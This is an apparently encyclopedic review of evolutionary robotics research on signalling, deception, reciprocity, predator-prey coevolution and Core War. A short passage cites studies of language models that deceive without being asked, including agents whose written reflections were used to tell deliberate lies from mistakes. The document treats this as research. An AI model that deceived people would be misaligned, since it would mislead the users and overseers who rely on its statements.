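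Mitri and colleagues attribute this variety to feedback between senders and receivers. When many robots light up at food, following light is useful, so most robots follow it, and a robot that lights up at food attracts competitors. As more robots stop lighting up there, following light becomes less useful and the robots' attraction to it weakens. A robot that still lights up at food attracts fewer competitors and loses fewer points. Eventually the loss is so small that mutation produces signallers about as fast as selection removes them.

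The measurements support this account only weakly. Selection against emitting light near food tended to be stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in just 11 of the 20 populations.

In another experiment, the researchers cut the rates of mutation and crossover a hundredfold after generation 250. Light production near food fell by only a third, from 12% of the time to 8%. If signalling had carried a constant disadvantage, the balance between mutation and selection would eventually have reduced signalling about a hundredfold. The small decline is consistent with very weak selection, although 250 generations may also have been too few for the population to reach a new balance.

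In this experiment, the light carried no less information when the robots signalled less. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots foraged better and gathered more densely at the food, so the light still revealed where the food was even though each robot signalled less often. A robot's presence can therefore reveal information that its signalling has evolved to hide.

### Later experiments on the origin of signals

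Other experiments have tested the idea that signals evolve from information given off by accident. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) simulated pairs of agents on a circle with a nest and five feeding sites, only one of which contained food. Only the sender could detect food, but the pair's score depended on how long the receiver spent at the site with food. They could communicate only when both were in the nest.

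None of the 40 populations evolved the strategy the researchers expected, in which the sender varies the strength of its signal with the location of the food. A sender that had found food close to the nest returned sooner, so its arrival time gave information about the food's location, and receivers evolved to use it. In 38 populations, performance fell when the researchers shifted the signal's start time.

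When Bernard and colleagues made senders move at a fixed speed, arrival times no longer varied and the agents evolved to use signal strength instead. This raised the final score from 0.47 to 0.51, but useful communication took 42 times as many generations to appear. Populations without the fixed speed had settled on arrival times, the worse system, because mutation could reach it sooner, much as some robot colonies settled on signalling poison.

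Montes-Gonzalez tested whether a signal evolves when receivers have another source of the same information. Two simulated robots with identical genomes searched for a feeding area that they could detect only by driving over it. Each could send a one-bit signal whose direction the other could detect. When the robots had a compass that pointed to the food, they stopped using the signal.

When the robots had no compass, three runs produced three different solutions with similar scores. In one the signal indicated food, in another it served as a permanent beacon, and in the third the robots did not use it. The compass result is weak evidence because it comes from a single run, but it agrees with Mitri and colleagues' finding that robots respond less to a signal that provides less information.

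A signal can also acquire a function its designer did not intend. *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (2026) describes a signal meant to help agents approach each other. It may have mainly helped stalled agents start moving again.

All these experiments gave agents a signalling channel from the start. According to Montes-Gonzalez, Matt Quinn objected that providing a channel assumes part of what the experiment is meant to explain, and showed that coordinated movement can become communication without one. The objection also applies to the blue lights, because the robots had to evolve when to shine and how to respond, but the researchers supplied the light and a camera that could detect it.

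None of these later experiments involved much conflict of interest, so they cannot show whether misleading signals would evolve again. In *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication*, Grouchy, D'Eleuterio and colleagues (2016) simulated robots that had to find mates. They pointed out that selection did not favour deception because both partners benefited from meeting. Signals related to a robot's position evolved in 99 of 100 runs, without any fitness function.

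### Populations of cooperators and deceivers

Researchers also use mathematical models, which leave out the robots' bodies and networks, to study when deceivers can persist. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, modelled a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. Conditional cooperators try to help only other cooperators. Honest defectors and deceivers never help, but deceivers give up d of their payoff to hide this.

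Conditional cooperators mistakenly help an honest defector in a proportion s of interactions. Deception succeeds with probability q, so they help a deceiver in a proportion p = q + s − qs. If x_C, x_T and x_H are the shares of conditional cooperators, deceivers and honest defectors, their average payoffs per round are:

- Conditional cooperator: (b − c)x_C − cp·x_T − cs·x_H
- Deceiver: bp·x_C − d
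- Honest defector: bs·x_C

Suppose b is 1.5, c is 0.5 and s is 0.2, as in McNally and Jackson's examples. In a population of conditional cooperators, everyone earns 1 and a rare honest defector would earn only 0.3. A rare deceiver who succeeds 80% of the time earns 1.26 − d, where d is the cost of deception, so it can invade when d is less than 0.26. If it succeeds only half the time, it earns 0.9 − d and cannot invade.

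Once deceivers have replaced the cooperators, they have nobody left to exploit, and each earns −d, the loss from concealment. Honest defectors conceal nothing and earn 0, so they take over. In this version of the model, deception appears only briefly, during the shift from cooperation to open defection.

Deceivers can persist if deception succeeds less often as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson set the probability that deception succeeds, q, to 1 − x_T, where x_T is the proportion of deceivers, so deception nearly always succeeds when it is rare. With the same values and a deception cost of 0.1, the population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers. Each earns 0.35, and honest defectors cannot invade because they would earn 0.15. If the cost of deception is below 0.05, deceivers replace all the cooperators, and honest defectors then replace the deceivers.

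McNally and Jackson justify deception's falling success rate partly by suggesting that cooperators learn to spot deception as it becomes common. Programs with fixed rules can become harder to deceive only between generations, as selection favours more suspicious variants. This can be slow. In the 2009 study, the robots' attraction to the light kept rising for 20 generations after the light had started to become less informative. A model in which detection improves immediately may therefore make coexistence look easier than it is for programs that do not learn.

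McNally and Jackson looked for evidence of their theory in 24 primate species. Species that showed more of three cooperative behaviours (forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young) had more reports of deception, even after they accounted for brain structure and how much each species had been studied. But most of the reports are anecdotes, and the researchers consider the result only initial support.

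Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of deception*, studied groups of five players rather than pairs. Each player could contribute 1 point to a common pool, which was tripled and divided among the players. Some players gave up points to punish those who did not contribute, and loners stayed out of the game for a small fixed payoff. Deceivers contributed nothing but passed as contributors, so ordinary punishers did not punish them. Interrogators gave up points to find and punish deceivers.

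The researchers started populations of 100 with nothing but defectors and ran each version 1,000 times. These were the average shares when agents always copied a better-scoring strategy:

| Strategies added to cooperators, defectors and loners | Contributors | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|
| Pool and individual punishers | 99% | 0% |
| The same, plus deceivers | 20% | 62% |
| Deceivers, pool punishers and interrogators | 19% | 59% |
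| Deceivers, individual punishers and interrogators | 20% | 60% |
| Deceivers and agents that combine pool punishment with interrogation | 13% | 60% |
| Deceivers and agents that combine individual punishment with interrogation | 77% | 16% |

Pool punishers pay for punishment in advance, while individual punishers pay for each defector they punish. The last combination restored cooperation only when imitation was strong. When imitation was weaker, 28% contributed and 49% free-rode.

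The formula for the cost of deception helps explain why punishment alone failed. This cost rises with the number of agents to fool and falls as trust rises, and trust depends only on how few open defectors there are. In a population of punishers with no open defectors, trust is complete and the cost of deception is zero. A deceiver then earns about 1 point more than the punishers around it because it does not contribute.

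These results depend heavily on how the researchers defined each strategy. They wrote deceivers into the model and exempted them from ordinary punishment, so the simulation shows when deception spreads but not how it could first arise. Agents also changed strategy by imitation or random exploration, not by reproduction. The blue-light experiments complement this work because misleading signals arose there from random networks.

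### Whether evolved signals are deceptive

Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing a false belief. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, point out that this definition excludes much of what biologists call deception, such as the signals of fireflies and butterflies that have simply evolved to mislead predators or prey. It also excludes the robots' behaviour, because nothing in a network of 30 connections represents what another robot believes, and the robots that follow the light have no beliefs to make false.

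Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, define deceptive states by function rather than intention, as states that have the function of causing misinformation. The function of an evolved trait is usually the effect for which selection favoured it. On this view, shining away from food was deceptive if it spread because it drew competitors to the wrong place, but not if it was left over from random signalling, even if it misled some robots. One could test this by introducing robots that never shine and robots that shine only away from food into a population that follows blue light. If the robots that shine away from food left more copies, misleading others would be part of the reason.

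Staying dark near food fits this definition less easily, because a robot that has no information about the food is not necessarily misinformed. Darkness would mislead a robot that had evolved to treat it as a sign that there was no food, but the 2009 study found only that robots evolved to conceal the food.

It is also harder to call a signal deceptive once receivers have adapted to it. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* discusses a predator that copies its prey's mating signal. If receivers respond in a way that accounts for both mates and predators sending the signal, it no longer changes their expectations in the wrong direction. By the end of the 2009 experiment, robots were only slightly attracted to a light that contained little information, so arguably the light no longer fooled them.

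This argument is not very convincing when receivers still suffer individual losses. In one stable outcome of the mating game in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, high-quality males always send the high-quality signal and low-quality males sometimes do. A female whose response to the signal is the best on average may still lose by mating with a particular low-quality male. Fallis and Lewis's *Animal deception and the content of signals* likewise offers an account of what signals mean on which mimicry misleads its victims, even though the receiver could correctly conclude that it is facing either the real thing or a mimic.

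Functional definitions can also include too much. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez constructs cases in which sender and receiver cooperate perfectly but some functional theories count their signals as deceptive. A signal that cannot distinguish every situation may sometimes mislead, even if both sides do best by using it. The stricter definition, which also requires harm to the receiver, excludes some of these cases. It also explains why a clone that shines in the wrong place by mistake is not exploiting its colony.

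Researchers who study language models have borrowed the functional approach. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) takes its definition from animal behaviour because it is unclear whether attributing intentions to these models is useful. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also sets aside the sender's intentions, but it requires the receiver to form a false belief. That requirement works for human receivers, but a definition for robots has to refer to a harmful response instead.

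Intent can also be defined without reference to mental states. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises one such definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose one policy over another. The test is whether the agent would still have preferred the policy if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. Staying dark would have no advantage over shining if something else kept competitors away from the food, so keeping them away is plausibly the reason that darkness evolved. But darkness spread through selection and the robots never chose between the two policies, so the test identifies the function of the behaviour without showing that any robot intended it.

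Language-model agents can write about their choices, which gives researchers a kind of evidence that the robots do not provide. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents revised their own strategies, and researchers analysed the agents' written reflections to separate deliberate lies from mistakes, though such reflections may not reveal what caused the behaviour.

Abdai and Miklósi (2022), in *After 150 years of watching*, draw a different lesson from the blue-light experiments. They argue that because such simple systems can evolve functionally deceptive behaviour, comparisons between agents should focus on how complex the deception is and how far it extends beyond a single context. Asking only whether an agent deceives is less informative, since a robot and a primate could both meet a functional definition of deception while differing greatly in what they can do.

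Experiments on birds that hide food show what such a comparison could measure. Scrub jays move their food to a new hiding place if another bird watched them hide it. Ravens hide food faster when they can hear other ravens behind a wall with a peephole, but their flexibility is limited, because they do not choose places out of sight of the hole. The behaviour of both species depends on who might be watching, although researchers disagree about whether the birds understand what others can see.

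The same approach would work for the robots. A robot that has found food could be tested with many competitors nearby, with a few, and alone. If it stays dark every time, it is following a fixed rule about food. If it stays dark only when competitors are near, its concealment also depends on their presence. The network could in principle detect them through its blue-light inputs, provided that they were shining.

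## Experiments in which reciprocity failed to evolve

Axelrod's game-playing programs evolved something close to tit for tat within 50 generations. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), the evolutionary biologist Jean-Baptiste André and the roboticist Stefano Nolfi looked for the same result in simulated robots that had to see, steer and find food as well as decide whether to help. They report that reciprocity never evolved.

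### Robots that could free a partner

Two robots shared an arena one metre square with two items of food. A robot scored a point for each item it drove over, and a new item then appeared elsewhere. Occasionally a robot got stuck, turned from green to blue, and could not feed until it broke free. Breaking free took an average of 2,000 time steps if the robot was alone, but only 400 if its partner stayed within a centimetre. The partner could not collect food while it waited.

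Help was valuable because robots got stuck often, after an average of 2,000 steps of free movement. A robot without help lost about half its time, while one that always received immediate help would have lost about a sixth.

André and Nolfi first evolved robots without memory, in populations of 100. Each robot's neural network had 182 connection strengths, which stayed fixed throughout its life. To measure how often robots helped by accident, the researchers made the stuck partner invisible. Robots paired with clones of themselves evolved to help about four times as often as chance. Robots paired with unrelated partners helped about a seventh as often as chance, because they steered away from stuck partners. A robot that ran into an immobile partner had trouble getting away.

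The researchers then gave unrelated robots an extra input that recorded the fraction of times their partner had freed them when they were stuck. The input started at its maximum, so every robot began a trial as if its partner had always helped. Partners stayed together for the whole 20,000-step trial, so the robots did not have to recognise anyone. Reciprocity only required their helping to depend on this input.

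In ten runs of 2,000 generations, the robots became good foragers but rarely helped, and the input had no detectable effect on how they treated their partners. Even if reciprocity evolved in a quarter of all runs, ten runs in a row would fail about 6% of the time, so the evidence that something systematic prevented it comes mainly from the control experiments.

### Could these robots have reciprocated?

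André and Nolfi tested whether the network could produce reciprocal helping at all by breeding for it directly. They fixed the memory input at 0 or 1 for a whole trial, rewarded robots for helping when it was 1, and penalised them for helping when it was 0. After 1,500 generations they had 800 genomes, from which they chose the one most likely to take over a selfish population from a single copy. This robot, named Reciprocator, foraged well and helped only when its memory input was high.

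Reciprocity might also have been a poor strategy in this arena. The researchers bred two more robots for comparison, Selfish, which almost never helped, and Helper, which always did. They then measured the average score of each robot (rows) with each kind of partner (columns):

| | With Selfish | With Helper | With Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 152 | 205 | 160 |
| Helper | 132 | 198 | 175 |
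| Reciprocator | 147 | 203 | 173 |

The payoffs to Selfish and Helper form a prisoner's dilemma. Reciprocator scores 5 points less than Selfish when the partner is Selfish, but 13 points more when the partner is a Reciprocator. In a population of only Selfish and Reciprocator, Reciprocator therefore does better once it makes up more than 5/18 of the population, or just over a quarter.

This invasion threshold is much higher than tit for tat's 6% in the ten-round game, partly because two Reciprocators earn only 173 points each, compared with 198 for two Helpers. Reciprocators probably earn less because a robot sometimes breaks free before its partner arrives. The robot's memory records this as its partner's failure to help, and the robot becomes less helpful, much as one mistake sets off retaliation between two tit-for-tat players.

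André and Nolfi put these scores into a conventional model in which any of the three strategies could mutate into any other in a single step. A population of 100 cycled between selfishness and reciprocity, and a population of 10,000 settled into a stable mixture of mostly Reciprocators. Game theory therefore predicts that reciprocity will evolve with the robots' payoffs.

Finally, the researchers added an average of one Reciprocator per generation to evolving populations of robots. Helping rose in all 15 runs and remained fairly common. The added robots were only 1% of the population, so they must have been leaving descendants. Chance could raise their numbers above the threshold because a lone Reciprocator scores only about 3% less than the Selfish robots around it. But because new Reciprocators kept arriving, this experiment does not show whether reciprocity would have lasted without the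 additions.

### Fifteen genes

Reciprocity was possible for the robots and advantageous once it was common enough, but the populations lacked a supply of mutants that reciprocated. To estimate how far a selfish robot was from reciprocity, André and Nolfi selected for robots that reciprocated efficiently while staying as genetically similar to Selfish as possible. They obtained 62 such genomes, which differed from Selfish at an average of 25 genes and a minimum of 15.

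Each gene consists of eight bits, and each bit has a 1% chance of flipping when a genome is copied. The probability that a given gene changes is therefore

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077

and the probability that 15 particular genes all change in the same birth is

0.077¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁷

That is about two births in 10¹⁷, and a run contained only about 200,000 births. Even this estimate is too high, because it counts any change to the 15 genes, including changes in the wrong direction.

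However, the calculation covers only the case in which a single birth changes all 15 genes that separate two particular genomes. Changes to other genes might also produce reciprocity, and the search could have missed a closer genome. Fifteen changes in one birth would not be unusual, since at this mutation rate a newborn robot differs from its parent at about 14 of its 182 genes. Changing the right 15 at once is hard, but it would be much easier if a lineage could accumulate the changes over many generations.

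For reciprocity to evolve, robots with only some of the changes it requires would have to survive and reproduce. The evolved populations did contain a few robots that helped more when their memory input was high, but these robots scored poorly and were present only because mutation kept producing them. Some were so attracted to their partners that they neglected to feed. Others got stuck against their partners after a collision, or took a long time to free them.

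New abilities are usually clumsy at first, and selection then improves them. A robot that finds food slightly better than its parent leaves more copies, even if it still finds food badly. But a robot that reciprocates better than its parent has an advantage only when enough of its partners already reciprocate. Among selfish robots, it gets nothing back for its help, so selection removes the ability before it can improve.

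*Mechanistic constraints and the unlikely evolution of reciprocal cooperation* (André, 2014) had already described this as a "bootstrapping" problem. Reciprocity combines two abilities, cooperating and responding to others' cooperation. Both must appear together and become fairly common, although selection favours neither without the other.

### Why the game models give a different answer

A table-based program that evolves to answer cooperation with cooperation does so perfectly from the start, and it has no steering or foraging for the change to disrupt. In the robots, the connections that affect helping also affect steering and foraging, so a change that promotes reciprocity can disrupt both.

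Even for simple strategies, the number of mutations needed to turn one into another depends on how one writes them down. In *Evolutionary parsimony*, André considers strategies that respond only to the other player's last move. Two letters describe each one, the first for its reply to cooperation and the second for its reply to defection. "Always defect" is DD, tit for tat is CD and "always cooperate" is CC, so tit for tat is one letter away from each of the others.

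The strategies are ordered differently if one counts the parts a machine would need to carry out each one. Always defect and always cooperate each need a single internal state and differ only in the action attached to it. Tit for tat needs a second state and rules for switching between the two, so it is further from always defect than always cooperate is. If evolution tends to take the simplest beneficial step available, as André assumes, conditional strategies will appear only when simpler ones cannot provide the same benefit.

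Small mutations do not by themselves rule out reciprocity. García and van Veelen's finite automata also mutated one state or transition at a time, and cooperation still evolved in them repeatedly. But those automata needed only a few changes, and many of the intermediate steps were neutral, so a population could pass through them by chance. In contrast, robots with only some of the changes needed for reciprocity lost points.

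Bernard, André and Bredeche (2016), in *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, tested the effect of how behaviour was coded by running the same game with a single gene that determined what an agent hunted, and then with a neural network of 410 connection strengths that steered a simulated robot. Each of two hunters could catch a hare for 50 points, with or without the other's help. If both were beside a stag when they caught it, each got 500 points, but a hunter that caught a stag alone got nothing. Each population had 20 members and started out hunting hares.

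Stag hunting took over in all 30 runs of the single-gene version. It evolved in only one of the 30 robot runs, and even in that run stags made up less than 30% of the prey.

Cheating cannot explain this failure, because both hunters do best when they hunt stags together. The threshold for stag hunting to succeed was also low. If hunters catch equal numbers of prey, hunting stags is better once more than one partner in ten also does so, and in a population of 20 a few mutants are enough. When a single gene controls the choice, each of those mutants is a complete stag hunter, but a robot has to prefer stags and also end up at the same stag as its partner. In the runs where cooperation did evolve, the robots circled each other as they moved towards their prey, which kept the partner in view.

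### Why signals had an easier start

Communication poses a similar problem because a signal and a suitable response to it must evolve together, as Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues (2020) note in *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*. The blue-light robots avoided this problem because they crowded around the food, which made following the light useful before any robot had evolved to signal.

The memory input did not give the stuck robots such a start. It indicated whether a robot's partner had helped, but that information was useful only if the partner's future help depended on how the robot behaved. In the table of scores, the best strategy against a Helper, which helps whatever happens, is Selfish, with 205 points, so a robot has no reason to help in return even if it can detect that its partner is generous.

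*Contingency in the Evolutionary Emergence of Reciprocal Cooperation* (André, 2015) states this as a general condition: selection favours conditional cooperation only if others' cooperation is already conditional to some extent. The model also requires that behaviour varies and that some cooperation has already evolved for another reason.

### Remedies that failed

Reciprocity failed to evolve even in populations that began with cooperation. André and Nolfi started with ten populations made up entirely of Helpers, so the helping only had to become conditional. In all ten, selection quickly reduced helping before any conditional form could arise.

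They also tested Axelrod and Hamilton's 1981 idea that, when only some partners are relatives, a partner's helpfulness might reveal whether it is one. A robot that helped only helpful partners would then direct its help towards relatives. For 1,000 generations, they paired each robot with either a clone or a random partner, with equal probability, and then ran another 1,000 generations without relatives. Reciprocity again failed to evolve. The robots had become so similar in how much they helped that helpfulness did not distinguish clones from strangers.

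Bernard and colleagues had partial success with the stag hunt by changing its conditions. Each change applied to 30 populations that began by hunting hares:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A lone hunter gets 50 points for a stag | Complete switch to stags in 2 runs; stags over half the prey in 3 more |
| Each robot hunts with its own clone | Cooperative hunting in 4 runs; stags over 75% of the prey in 2 more |
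| 6 prey in the arena instead of 18 | Stags over 30% of the prey in 9 runs |
| 30 prey in the arena instead of 18 | No cooperation |

Removing the risk of hunting a stag alone did surprisingly little to help the robots coordinate. In 25 of the 30 runs, they still hunted both kinds of prey alone. Having fewer prey made coordination easier because two hunters were more likely to arrive at the same animal by chance.

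### Following a partner

A later experiment produced a more effective solution, again from an ability that had evolved for another purpose. Bernard, Bredeche and André (2020), in *Indirect genetic effects allow escape from the inefficient equilibrium*, replaced hares with boars, which, like stags, robots had to hunt in pairs. A boar was worth 125 points to each hunter and a stag 250. All populations first evolved to hunt boars, and then had 6,000 generations to switch to stags.

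| Arena and robots | Runs in which stags became the main prey |
|---|---|
| One boar and one stag | 0 of 30 |
| Nine boars and nine stags | 12 of 30 |
| Nine of each, with separate networks for two roles | 22 of 30 |

The more complicated arena made the switch easier. With a single boar, both hunters could go straight to it without paying attention to each other. With nine boars, they had to choose the same one, and they evolved to keep track of each other by circling.

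In the last version, mutation could duplicate a robot's network. When two robots with duplicated networks met, the software assigned each a different copy. One copy evolved into a leader, which chose the prey, and the other into a follower, which joined the leader there.

Following changes what a partly formed preference for stags is worth. Suppose a mutant chooses a stag with probability P and a boar otherwise. If its partner always goes to a boar, the hunt succeeds only when the mutant does the same, so the mutant's average is

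125(1 − P)

which falls as P rises. If the partner follows the mutant to either animal, the average is

250P + 125(1 − P) = 125(1 + P)

which rises with P from the very first step. Selection can then build the preference gradually.

Mutation almost never turned a boar hunter into a stag hunter. When Bernard and colleagues generated 100,000 mutants of a good boar hunter, only 192 had more than a 1% chance of choosing a stag, and none hunted stags exclusively. If the mutant is a leader, its partner follows it, so one mutation changes the behaviour of both robots.

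Bernard and colleagues suggest that the same principle could apply to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the hunt is a much easier case. A follower gains from every successful hunt, whichever animal the leader picks, whereas a robot that stops to free its partner gives up food and may get nothing back.

### Routes to reciprocity itself

Reciprocity does exist in nature, so some populations must have overcome the bootstrapping problem. Peer Community In, an organisation through which researchers review each other's papers, listed these rare cases as an open question in its recommendation of André and Nolfi's study.

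André analyses one possible answer using an "investment game". An individual repeatedly decides whether to invest in a partner, without knowing in advance which of three situations it is in:

- Investing pays regardless of what the partner does.
- Investing pays only if the partner gives something back.
- Investing never pays.

Selection favours investors that try once and continue only if they benefit, even if no partner ever gives anything back. Once such investors are common, a partner in the second situation gains by rewarding them, because otherwise they stop investing. The investor's response evolves first, and the partner's reward then exploits it, much as the robots' light came to exploit an existing attraction.

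This route does not always work, because an investor might evolve to recognise the first situation by some other sign and never test the second. Geoffroy and André (2021), in *The emergence of cooperation by evolutionary generalization*, used machine-learning techniques to model when the transfer happens. In their model, reciprocity emerged if the abilities to cooperate and to reward cooperation extended beyond the circumstances in which they had first evolved. André and Nolfi left testing this kind of scenario in robots to later work.

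*Repeated games with partner choice* reports that substantially more cooperation evolves in simulations where individuals can leave a bad partner, partly because this option changes who interacts with whom.

Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021), in *Nothing better to do?*, studied partner choice in agents with evolved neural networks. One network ranked patches of resources, using the number of agents already there and how much they had cooperated. A second network set the agent's own level of cooperation without information about how much others cooperated, so agents could choose partners but could not reciprocate.

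Being choosy about partners can benefit an agent before any other agent is choosy, as long as some partners are more generous than others. Selection then favours generosity, because generous agents attract choosy partners. The researchers created the variation in generosity themselves, by randomly raising or lowering each agent's cooperation in every generation.

Cooperation still evolved only under narrow conditions. When a patch was best shared by two agents, a population of 100 needed at least 50 patches for cooperation to evolve. With fewer, the patches were overcrowded, so agents gained nothing by attracting another partner. When the best group size was three or more, cooperation did not evolve at any number of patches tested, because one agent's generosity had too little effect on how attractive its patch was.

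## Coevolving rivals and self-replicating programs

Coevolving rivals avoid the bootstrapping problem that held back reciprocity. A predator that steers slightly better than its parent immediately catches more prey, whatever other predators do. But the prey are evolving too, and their next change may make the improvement useless.

### Predators and prey

Floreano and Nolfi studied this with populations of 80 predator robots and 80 prey robots, in a set-up described by Floreano and Keller. Each robot had a simple neural network and most of its distance sensors on one side, like the robots that evolved to drive around a maze. The prey could drive twice as fast as the predators, but could detect them only within half a centimetre. The predators had a camera that could detect prey from up to a metre away.

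One predator and one prey met in a square arena for up to two minutes. Predators scored more the sooner they touched the prey, and prey scored more the longer they escaped. Each robot faced the best opponents of the previous five generations. The researchers ran ten replicates of 100 generations in simulation and three of 25 generations with real robots. In both settings, the populations cycled through a set of strategies. One of the simulated runs went like this:

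1. Turning on the spot. Most robots of both kinds started out this way.
2. Interception. The prey began to drive fast, and the predators tracked them and cut them off.
3. Reckless pursuit. The predators became so good at catching prey that they lost the ability to avoid walls. They nearly always reached the prey before they could crash, so selection hardly acted on crashing.
4. Backing away. The prey waited for the predator and reversed when it came close. This failed when the predator approached from a side without sensors.
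5. The "spider". The prey went back to driving fast, now along the walls. Predators then backed against a wall and waited. Their bodies reflected less infrared light than the white walls, so the prey's sensors detected them too late.
6. Spinning. The prey rotated in place, which made an approach from the blind side less likely. On detecting a predator, they reversed with their better-equipped side towards it.

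The spider strategy looks like an ambush, but it required only a network that made the predator back up to a wall and stop. The concealment came from the predator's body, which reflected poorly.

No strategy lasted, because each worked only against what the opponents were doing at the time. Nolfi and Floreano, in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, show how this can lead back to the starting point. They simulated populations of 100 predators and 100 prey in which a robot simply won or lost each contest. Two broad strategies kept reappearing on each side, with these likely winners:

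| | Prey waits near a wall | Prey keeps moving fast |
|---|---|---|
| Predator chases | Predator | Prey |
| Predator stays put and attacks what comes close | Prey | Predator |

In every pairing of strategies, the losing side can win by changing its strategy. When predators chase and prey wait, selection favours fast prey. Once the prey are fast, selection favours predators that stay put, then prey that wait, and then predators that chase again. In the run with the best-performing robots, the prey evolved fast movement in generation 21, abandoned it 15 generations later, and evolved it again in generations 58 and 98. The prey usually switched first.

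The cycles in the repeated prisoner's dilemma often depended on neutral variants that spread by chance. Here no neutral variants had to spread first, because every switch brought an immediate advantage.

### Telling an arms race from a cycle

In an arms race, both sides keep getting better, but their scores may not show it because each robot's score depends on its current opponents. If predators and prey improve equally fast, predators catch the same proportion of prey as before, and the same can happen if neither side improves. Researchers call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. *God Save the Red Queen! Competition in Co-Evolutionary Robotics* uses the name for how a competing species keeps changing what counts as fit. Floreano and Mattiussi, in *Coevolution*, conclude that fitness does not indicate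 progress when opponents evolve.

Nolfi and Floreano therefore saved the best predator and the best prey of every generation and tested each against the best opponents of all 100 generations, a method they call the Master Tournament. In an ideal arms race, a predator or prey robot from generation 80 would beat every opponent from earlier generations. In a cycle, the result depends on which strategies meet, regardless of the generations they come from.

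The basic experiment looked like a cycle. Average performance in the tournament did not rise over the 100 generations, and predators did about as well against later prey as against earlier prey. Three changes made progress more likely:

- Older opponents. Each robot faced opponents drawn at random from all previous generations, so a strategy could not spread if it worked only against the latest ones. Performance rose steadily.
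- Better senses for the prey. With a camera covering 240 degrees, prey could refine an escape strategy and did not have to replace it. Performance rose on both sides.
- Varied surroundings. Robots met in five arenas, some with obstacles. Avoiding obstacles is useful whatever the opponent does, so a sudden switch that sacrifices this ability is less likely to pay. Performance rose in some runs, but on average only slightly and only for the first 20 generations.

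Testing against older opponents does not always produce better robots. When the prey had cameras, robots that had evolved this way tended to lose to robots that had faced only recent opponents, because selection had partly favoured behaviour that worked against rivals that no longer existed.

Even the robots that had improved had weaknesses. Nolfi and Floreano stopped the evolution of the best ones and evolved new opponents against them from random genomes. In the basic experiment and all three variations, the new opponents soon won nearly every time. If every strategy has a simple counter-strategy, a population can do no better than switch to whatever works at the moment, so cycling is not a failure. A robot that learned could switch strategies during its lifetime.

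Coevolution did have an advantage in a more complicated arena with 13 obstacles and robots that could sense each other's lamps. There, predators that evolved from random genomes against a fixed, highly evolved prey robot mostly failed. In eight of ten runs, even the best predator caught the prey less than 15% of the time. Nearly all the early predators scored zero, so selection had almost no differences in score to act on. Coevolving predators avoided this problem because their first prey were as unskilled as they were.

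### Core War

Programs can also fight inside a computer's memory, as in Core War, a game that A. K. Dewdney popularised in *Scientific American* in the mid-1980s. *The Garden* (Andersen, 2001) describes the rules. Two programs start at random places in a circular memory, usually of 8,000 cells, and take turns executing one instruction each. Instructions can copy cells, do arithmetic or jump elsewhere. A "split" instruction starts an additional process, which shares the program's turns. A process dies when it executes an invalid instruction, such as a cell that contains only data, and a program loses when all its processes are dead. A win is worth three points and a tie is worth one.

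Players have found several basic strategies. Bombers write data cells blindly throughout memory. Scanners look for the opponent first and then overwrite the area where they find it. "Papers" copy themselves to many places, and "imps" consist of a single instruction that repeatedly copies itself one cell ahead.

Perry (1991) reported in *Core Wars Genetics* that random code could evolve into successful programs within a few generations. Ten years later, Andersen evolved populations of up to 1,000 programs and got mostly bombers and papers, which need little coordination between their parts. In one early bomber, only three of the ten instructions mattered. Most decent human-written programs scored over 100 out of 300 on a standard benchmark of 12 opponents, but no evolved program had. None was good enough for even the lowest place on the main "hills", online rankings in which each newcomer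 fights all the programs already listed.

Programs scored much higher when they had instructions that can add one to an address each time they run, which let a loop move through memory with fewer parts. The mutation rate mattered far less than the instruction set. For about three weeks, a programming error mutated offspring so heavily that mutation contributed almost nothing, but crossover still produced programs that scored about 110 on Andersen's own benchmark, compared with 120 without the error.

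Evolution did much better in small memories. *Evolving Assembly Programs*, by Corno, Sanchez Sanchez and Squillero, reports that their program White Noise became champion of the most competitive "tiny" hill in August 2004, the first machine-written program to do so. It defeated more than 70 human-written challengers and kept its place for nine months, even though its code was public. Their software could also absorb existing programs, so this success does not show how well random code alone would have done.

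The "nano" hill is smaller still, with 80 memory cells and programs of at most five instructions. Sanchez Sanchez, Schillaci and Squillero report in *Evolving Warriors for the Nano Core* (2006) that evolution reproduced the structure of the reigning champion there and also found a self-modifying program with a new strategy. By November 2008, evolution had produced 23 of the 50 programs on the hill and 40 of the 50 that had survived longest in its history.

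The difference in size helps to explain the difference in results. An instruction can contain two addresses. There are 64 million possible address pairs with 8,000 cells but only 6,400 with 80, so a random change is far more likely to produce a useful pair in the smaller game. Five instructions also leave little room for the elaborate scanning that human authors use in the full game. Evolution has nevertheless had some success in the full game. corewar.info's *Corewar Evolver* credits software by Barkley Vowk with the first evolved programs to enter one of the '94 hills. Language models have since written Core War programs too.

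Corno, Sanchez and Squillero (2003) found in *Exploiting co-evolution and a modified island model* that coevolution was essential at the beginning of the process but could be misleading at the end. This fits the results from the robots. Weak rivals give random programs something to beat, but a program that beats its current rivals is not necessarily good against human-written ones.

### A parasite from a single error

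Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, has no scoring, whereas Core War software still counts wins. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes runs that each started with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, which did nothing except copy itself. The memory had room for about 60,000 instructions, and each program received short turns of processor time. Once the memory was 80% full, a routine called the "reaper" removed programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that made many errors were removed sooner. Copying errors flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

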